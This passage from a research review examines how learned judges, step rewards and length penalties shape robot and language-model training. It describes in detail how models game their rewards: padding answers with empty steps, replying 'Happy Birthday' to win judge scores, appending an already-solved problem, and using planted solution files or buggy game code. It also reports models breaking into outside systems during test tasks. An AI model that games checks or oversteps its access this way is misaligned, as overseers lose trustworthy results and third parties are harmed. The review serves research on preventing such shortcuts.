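Filtering recordings is a much safer use of a judge. Hu and colleagues used a judge to pick the useful parts of 4,096 simulated attempts, then trained a policy to imitate them. The policy succeeded 13.7 percentage points more often than one trained on unfiltered data. But the recordings were fixed before the judge saw them, so the policy could not search for the judge's mistakes.

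### Adding the judge's own mistakes to its training

Luo and colleagues train each success classifier on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which take around five minutes to collect. If needed, they add images that the classifier wrongly passed or rejected. The classifiers are generally more than 95 per cent accurate, and the policies trained with them succeeded in every test. So a judge doesn't have to be perfect, at least when a person watches the training and can take over. Because the method combines several safeguards, the results don't show how much the added images contributed.

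Singh and colleagues measured the effect of correcting the judge, an image classifier, during training. At regular intervals, the robot shows a person the image that the classifier scores as most likely to be a success, and the person says whether it is one. Asking about the most uncertain images, a common choice in other work, worked less well. A policy exploits false successes, which can only be among the images that the classifier scores highly.

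They also tried treating every state the robot visits as a failure, a fix that needs no extra answers. Some of those states are real successes, but the user's example images of success offset the wrong labels. Nothing offsets the failure label on a state that merely looks finished, so its score falls. The table shows success rates over ten attempts on a real robot.

| Task | Plain classifier | With human answers | With visited states as failures | With both |
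|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

People answered only 25 to 75 questions per task, fewer than one for every 200 steps. The result is the clearest evidence that correcting a judge while the policy trains can turn complete failure into success. It also fits the finding of Ibarz and colleagues that Atari agents persistently exploited a reward model only when it was frozen. However, the person still judges from an image, so they might miss the skipped scan or the simulated grasp.

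### Failed, relabeled and reversed examples

General-purpose judges can't rely on a person for every new task, so their developers try to supply examples of failure in advance. Real failures are scarce in most collections, so Lee and colleagues make artificial ones from successful videos. They cut some videos short and pair others with an instruction the robot didn't follow. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when it is paired with an instruction to clean the pot.

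These examples reduced the smaller model's average error from 1.45 to 0.85 points. Leaving out the shortened videos raised it to 1.08. The artificial failures made no difference on recordings from the one type of robot whose real failures were already in the training data. Evidently, real failures from one type of robot didn't teach the model to recognize failures on others.

Liang and colleagues add comparisons between whole attempts to the training and play parts of successful videos backward, so that the score should fall. On unfamiliar robots and scenes, training on comparisons as well as time labels raised τ from 0.31 to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The gap between the average final scores of successful and failed attempts grew from 0.08 to 0.24 and then to 0.32.

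Reversed videos are a poor substitute for videos of some real mistakes. A dropped cup, for example, doesn't retrace its path to the table. Better ranking also doesn't guarantee better training. Nie and colleagues found that comparisons between whole attempts hardly helped their policies.

### Checking one prediction against another

*Robo-Dopamine* has an optional check for unfamiliar scenes, where a progress model may give high scores for no good reason. The model estimates progress once by comparing the current images with the start and once by comparing them with the goal. If the estimates disagree, the score moves less. The weight on the new estimate is

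w = exp(−α × (difference / average)²)

where α sets how strict the check is. At α = 20, the value for its simulated tasks, estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 give a weight of about 0.001, so the score stays almost where it was.

Dividing the difference between the two estimates by their average makes the check strict early in a task and lenient near the end, where a false completion would occur. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.007 when the average is 0.2, but 0.80 when the average is 0.95. Both estimates come from the same model and the same images, so a convincing fake could raise both. The paper's main comparison tests a simpler step, averaging several estimates, so it doesn't show how well this check works.

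Hu and colleagues instead have a language model look at the video again. One instance lists the events in an attempt, and a second checks each event against further frames and close-ups before assigning progress. For instance, it may confirm an apparent grasp by checking that the object moves with the hand in later frames. When this system reviewed Robometer's scores on the wrong-object videos, the share of time without a false rise went from 24 to 92 per cent. But it needs the whole recording, so it can't reward a robot during an attempt.

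### Measuring distance instead of time

Wang, Tang and colleagues measure progress by distance instead of elapsed time. Their method, PRIME, builds one graph from the frames of all demonstrations. It links consecutive frames, as well as frames from different demonstrations if the robot's position and the camera images are similar. A link's length is the distance the gripper moves, plus a small term for how far its fingers move. A frame's remaining distance is the length of the shortest path from it to a successful end. Progress is the reduction in that distance, so idling earns nothing and drifting away from the hole counts as negative progress.

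On 120 pairs of moments that differed only in fine positioning, PRIME picked the one further along in the task 92.5 per cent of the time. The best of the other methods, simple time labels, was right 70.0 per cent of the time. The gain was smaller for policies trained in simulation, which succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time with PRIME as the judge, 60.8 per cent with time labels and 54.0 per cent with a reward for success alone. The first two results varied by about six points between training runs, so the difference between them is uncertain.

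PRIME could make the hidden-step problem worse. If a bottle in the gripper looks much the same before and after the scan, and the arm is in a similar position, the graph may link the two moments directly. The shortest path then leaves out the scan. Because PRIME is designed to ignore wasted motion, it would treat the movement toward the camera as drift, with no way to detect that the scan was the point of the task.

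### What evidence would settle the dispute

To settle whether a learned judge can tell finished work from work that only looks finished, researchers need to measure how often it passes unfinished attempts by the policy that trained against it, and whether that rate rises or falls as training continues. Larger tests on existing recordings won't be enough. To identify the unfinished attempts, researchers would need people to inspect them or a sensor that the judge doesn't use, such as a force sensor for a grasp.

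A good experiment would compare policies trained with a frozen judge, with a judge that people keep correcting, and with rewards from people, keeping the rest of the training the same. If correcting the judge eliminated false completions and the resulting policies matched those trained by people, a better judge would be enough for tasks where the only danger is a result that looks finished but isn't. Lee and colleagues' comparison with human rewards is a start, but reliably distinguishing success rates of 80 and 90 per cent takes about 200 attempts per policy, not 20.

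The tasks should also include a step that leaves no trace in the final image. For example, a robot could put every bottle in the basket without scanning any, and even a perfect judge of the final image would approve every attempt. If the robot stopped skipping the scans only when the developers added the scanner's log to the reward, the fault would lie in their definition of a finished task, which a more accurate judge could not fix.

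## Whether step rewards and length penalties remove shortcuts in language models

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check whether a task is finished, so developers depend less on a learned judge. But the reward then arrives only at the end, and many developers add other terms, such as a reward for good intermediate steps or a penalty for long answers. Researchers disagree about whether these additions remove shortcuts or replace them with new ones.

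### An answer as an episode

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, treat this as an episode. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and each action adds a token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. An outcome reward for a math problem might be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with no separate reward for earlier tokens.

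According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025), developers commonly set the discount factor to 1 for this kind of training. A right answer is then worth the same after 200 tokens as after 20,000, so the reward itself doesn't push the model to hurry.

A programmed check might compare the final answer with a stored one, or run unit tests, which check whether code gives the right output for chosen inputs. A learned reward instead estimates correctness, and it is reliable only on answers like those in its training data. Liu and colleagues explain that this is why developers who use a learned reward usually penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues drop this penalty when a program does the checking. But a program checks only what its author specified, so a lucky guess can pass a comparison of final answers,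 and faulty code can pass weak unit tests.

### A reward for every good step

A process reward model is trained to score each step of an answer. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained one on automatic labels. To label a step, they had a language model try eight times to finish the solution from there, and they marked the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step usually passes this test because the model can still reach the right answer after it.

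They then trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on the sum of the step scores plus a reward for a right answer. It learned to write long lists of useless steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored above 0.9, and ended with single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward was 146, while a right answer is worth 5 under Gao and colleagues' weights, so the model had the same incentive as the robot that hovered above the shelf.

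Neither a constant penalty per step nor averaging the step scores reliably helped. With the penalty, an empty step still raises the total reward if its score exceeds the penalty. Averaging stops the reward from growing just because there are more steps, but repeating a high-scoring step raises the average. When Gao and colleagues padded solutions by hand, a padded solution could score higher than the original under either method.

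They proposed two others. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at 0, so good steps earn nothing and bad steps lose something. Differencing gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The step before last keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for the answer. For an answer with K steps and scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the step rewards add up to

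(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s_{K−2} − s_{K−1}) + s_{K−1} = s₁

Every score except the first cancels, so the step rewards can't total more than 1, the highest possible score, however long the answer is. Scores also cancel in potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the current score from the next one, so its guarantee doesn't apply to these step rewards.

Training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that point onward. With differencing, this sum equals the step's own score plus the reward for the answer, so a step gets no credit for the scores of later steps. The model still has a small incentive to add useless steps. When it is ready to finish, it gets credit only for the answer if it stops, but gets an extra 0.9 if it adds a useless step that scores 0.9. Clipping the scores before differencing removes this incentive, because no step can then score above 0.

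The table shows accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the middle column, the model always picks the most likely token, and in the last column, it samples tokens at random from its predicted probabilities.

| Reward | Likeliest tokens (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Right answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With summed step scores | 11.2 | 14.7 |
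| With clipped scores | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With differenced scores | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| With both | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The corrections prevent the collapse, but the step scores then contribute little. Gao and colleagues tested six models, comparing the combined method with a reward for correct answers alone. The combined method changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the models always chose the most likely token, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points when answers were sampled.

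### Scoring an answer by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on summed step scores can learn to think about a problem without solving it. Suppose an answer has three planning steps that score 0.8 each, followed by a faulty calculation that scores −0.6. The scores from the first step onward add up to 1.8, so training makes the planning more likely even though it led to an error. Training also makes the calculation less likely, so after enough updates the model plans and then stops.

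Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. A step's return is the lowest score from that step to the end, except that steps after the worst one get 0. In this example, all four steps have a return of −0.6, so training discourages the whole path to the error. Padding no longer increases the return, because extra steps can't raise a minimum.

In practice, PURE multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight

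wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. With T set to 0.1, almost all the weight falls on the worst step.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks before training. Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, and the average fell to about 30 per cent by step 80. The minimum rule reached 49.3 per cent without checking any final answers, compared with 48.3 per cent for a reward based only on right answers. Combining the minimum rule with answer checks on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3 per cent.

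Most of the last gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined method scored 82.5 per cent and answer checks alone scored 60.0 per cent. On the other four benchmarks, the combined method averaged about 46.0 per cent and answer checks alone about 45.3 per cent. The improvement was more even on Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, which averaged 43.8 per cent with answer checks alone and 47.6 per cent with both.

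The minimum rule also created a new shortcut. Adding a step can lower the minimum score but never raise it, so an answer with almost no steps is the safest. Around step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to answer problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all, and the judge gave these replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the judge reading from left to right, so its score for a step can't reflect that nothing follows. Their explanation and the minimum rule both fit the result. This kind of failure occurred in every run that relied on step scores alone, while the run with answer checks on a tenth of the problems stayed stable.

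Another version of the method produced answers with a single very long step. To judge whether an answer was better than usual, it subtracted the average step score of other answers at every step. Answers with more steps therefore had more subtracted, which favored fewer steps, just as a per-step penalty makes a robot hurry.

Programmed checks didn't prevent every failure either. In one run with doubled step scores, some long, repetitive answers ended in the right result, so they passed the check and earned the full reward. Accuracy collapsed within five updates. Marking such answers as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

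### More steps, or only one

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a judge that writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict on the answer. One of their rewards was

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0. The model learned to split simple arithmetic into many tiny steps, and a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later on. If one step is wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises only from 94.7 to 97.4 per cent, which adds about 0.01 to the reward.

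Such a small gain can matter because of the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It generates a group of answers to each problem, here 16, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers get the same verdict, the step scores alone determine which ones training favors, and the division magnifies small differences.

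Another reward in *ScalePRM* had the opposite effect, leading the model to pack its whole solution into one step. The reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, so each of ten correct steps earned 0.1 while a single correct step earned 1.

When the reward depended only on the judge's verdict, the model attached an unrelated problem it could already solve. The judge graded that problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this with format rules that allow exactly one answer and no text after it.

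With these rules, models trained on the verdict-only reward averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent for a reward that used the known answers. This is a good result for a learned judge, but it doesn't support rewarding individual steps, because the model received one reward for the whole answer even though the judge examined every step.

It may be safer to use step judgments to decide which part of an answer to penalize. In *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model finds the first mistake in each wrong answer, and training penalizes only the text from that point on. The text before the mistake can also earn a bonus proportional to the credit a right answer would get. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of math problems.

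| Treatment of wrong answers | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize the whole answer | 61.7 | 1,279 |
| Spare the correct start | 65.7 | 1,506 |
| Give the correct start half credit | 64.7 | 1,481 |
| Give the correct start full credit | 64.0 | 1,959 |

Han and colleagues think the full bonus encouraged the model to stretch out the easy part of a problem before reaching the hard part. The bonus still did better than penalizing the whole answer, so it reduced but did not cancel the benefit of the step judgments.

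### An agent that kept looking

Language models that work as agents use tools over many turns and have to decide when to stop and submit a result. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit movie trailers. Depending on the task, it had to choose shots, put them in order, trim them, or add sound and transitions. The outcome reward depended on the finished edit, and a separate language model scored each turn.

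The experiment compared training on the outcome alone with two ways of adding the turn scores. One kept their weight at 0.5 throughout, and the other reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

| Measure | Outcome only | Step reward throughout | Step reward phased out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 1 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score for sound and transitions | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
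| Attempts that ran out of budget | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52 | 166 | 100 |

When the step reward was kept throughout training, the agent looked at more footage and reasoned longer, but it often failed to commit to a result. The step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Zhao and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the step reward taught the agent useful habits early on, which it then overused until its budget ran out.

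Each turn's score counted only relative to the same turn in other attempts at the task, so longer attempts didn't get a larger total, as they did with the summed scores of Gao and colleagues. The delay may therefore have come from how the judge scored different actions. If it scored viewing another shot above handing in the edit, that alone would reward delay.

Phasing out the step reward helped mainly with the longest task, sound and transitions. On the other three tasks, it averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. Zhao and colleagues chose when to phase it out after seeing the outcome reward fall in the other run, so a new task might need a different schedule. They tested each final model four times, which doesn't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

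### Time pressure that nobody added

Training can make answers longer or shorter even when the reward doesn't depend on length. Liu and colleagues trace one such effect to GRPO's practice of dividing each answer's advantage by its number of tokens. Suppose a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. Each token then gets ±0.01 in a 100-token answer, but only ±0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore reinforces right answers more strongly when they are short, and discourages wrong answers less when they are long.

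They removed the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation, and wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. Popular software for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older training method, also divided by length in the same way.

Other work supports the general pattern. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. In *R²PO* (2026), GRPO raised the average length of incorrect answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. That comparison used only 100 problems, so a change this small could be noise.

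Fatemi and colleagues found a related effect in PPO. For an answer of T tokens, they show that the average loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is roughly proportional to

−R / (T(1 − λ))

where R is the final reward minus the value predicted just before it, and λ controls how far back the credit for a reward reaches. With R = −0.5 and a common setting of λ = 0.95, this gives 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. A wrong answer therefore incurs a smaller loss the longer it is. With a positive R, the loss is lowest for short answers.

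This reverses the rule for rewards given at every step, where positive rewards encourage lingering and negative ones encourage hurrying. Here the single reward comes at the end, and each part of a longer answer gets a smaller share of it.

Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer earned the same reward, −0.5, so the model can't have learned that longer reasoning works better. Its answers still grew longer as the loss fell.

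They dispute part of Liu and colleagues' explanation. A longer answer has a larger divisor, but it also has more tokens to add up, so the total push doesn't simply shrink. In their account, a negative advantage makes the end marker less likely at the point where a wrong answer stopped, so the model writes for longer. Both mechanisms could operate at once. The experiment that removed the divisions suggests that the divisions matter, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the end marker.

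Longer answers don't always reflect better reasoning. One model that Fatemi and colleagues examined averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers on a mathematics benchmark and 11,519 for wrong ones. But hard problems cause both long answers and mistakes, so these figures don't show that cutting an answer short would make it right. To shorten answers, they add a second round of training on problems that the model can solve at least occasionally. When the model answers correctly, this training favors shorter answers, and they report much shorter reasoning with no loss of accuracy.

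### Charging for length

A length penalty works like a per-step penalty, and it can make giving up on a hard problem the best choice for the model. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning raise the chance of success from 2 to 10 per cent. If the penalty applies to every answer, right or wrong, the reasoning is worthwhile only when the penalty is below 0.008 per thousand tokens. Above that, the model gets a higher expected reward by guessing immediately.

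If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, reasoning still beats guessing at penalties up to ten times higher. With a penalty of c per thousand tokens, the long attempt has an expected reward of 0.1 × (1 − 10c) and the guess has 0.02, so reasoning is better for any c below 0.08. Shortening a wrong answer also no longer raises its reward.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a penalty of this second kind. It adds the following to the reward for a right answer:

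−α(1 − e^(−αδ)) × (length − average length) / standard deviation

The average and standard deviation are calculated from only the correct answers in the group, δ is the number of correct answers, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The length penalty is weaker on hard problems, where fewer answers are correct. With α = 0.2, a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average loses about 0.07 if two answers in the group are correct and 0.19 if sixteen are.

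The same method gives any answer that exceeds the length limit a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. This discourages endless reasoning, but it also gives a model close to the limit an incentive to guess rather than risk going over.

A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes several other designs. The simplest always ranks a shorter correct answer above a longer one. Another penalizes long answers less, so that hard problems get enough reasoning. A method called AutoThink lowers the reward for correct answers as they get longer and raises it for wrong ones, to encourage a fuller analysis of failures. AutoThink therefore deliberately creates the pattern that Liu and colleagues regard as a bias.

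Step rewards and length penalties can also offset each other. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared three rewards for a model that answers questions about sound. With an outcome reward alone, answers shrank until they contained almost no reasoning. Adding a step reward without a length penalty made them grow until training became unstable. With both the step reward and the length penalty, length stabilized and accuracy improved. The balance depends on the weights, and weights that suit one task may bring back either problem on another.

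### Does hard training make agents obsessed with finishing?

In August 2026, some commentators argued more broadly that rewarding completion on hard tasks replaces a model's other tendencies, such as honesty or respect for rules, with an obsession with finishing. Developers get the most out of reinforcement learning on tasks that a model usually fails, they said, and success on such tasks leaves no room for anything that doesn't raise the score. They cited incidents in which models broke into outside organizations' systems while working on test tasks. They proposed training on easier tasks, which a model passes about one time in four.

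The incidents show that models sometimes pursue a task past obvious limits, but they don't show that difficult training is the cause. Newer models are also better at finding shortcuts and have more access to tools and networks. Some may have learned particular shortcuts from training tasks with faulty checks, in which case the remedy would be better checks, not easier tasks.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled test of how often language models take shortcuts. The models played text-based games with access to a simulated file system that contained planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file with the solution or game code with a bug. A program recorded whether a model used them. Across 12 models and 21 games, models took a shortcut in 17 per cent of attempts on average. The rate ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1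 Fast.

To vary the difficulty, Roth and colleagues allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffled a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. Most of the five models in this test took shortcuts more often as the games got harder. That fits the August argument, but an ordinary reward for completion should produce the same pattern. A shortcut that always works raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points when honest play wins 90 per cent of the time, and by 90 points when honest play wins 10 per cent of the time.

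In one version of the August argument, a state resembling desperation drives the shortcuts. Roth and colleagues told models that they would be punished for losing, or that their existence depended on winning. These threats made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts under greater pressure. The result counts somewhat against that version, although a threatening prompt may not reproduce what happens inside a model after repeated failure.

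Explicitly forbidding shortcuts made them less common in all five models but didn't eliminate them. A model that had taken one shortcut usually took more in later games played with the earlier ones still in memory. Roth and colleagues call this addictive, but it could also be because the model already knows where to find the solution file. Their program counts merely opening that file as a shortcut, so some cases may reflect curiosity.

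These tests all used fully trained models, so they can't show which part of training produced the behavior. Farquhar and colleagues did trace specific shortcuts to ordinary reinforcement learning by comparing it with MONA, but they did not show that it produces a general tendency to prioritize finishing tasks.

To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of one model with equally reliable checks, one on tasks the model passes 25 per cent of the time and the other on tasks it passes 2 per cent of the time. They would then measure how often each copy takes planted shortcuts on new tasks of the same difficulty. They would also need to compare the copies at the same level of skill, since the harder training might produce a more capable model. They could train another two copies on equally difficult tasks, one with sound checks and the other with faulty ones. If only the faulty checks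 increased shortcuts, making tasks easier would be the wrong remedy.
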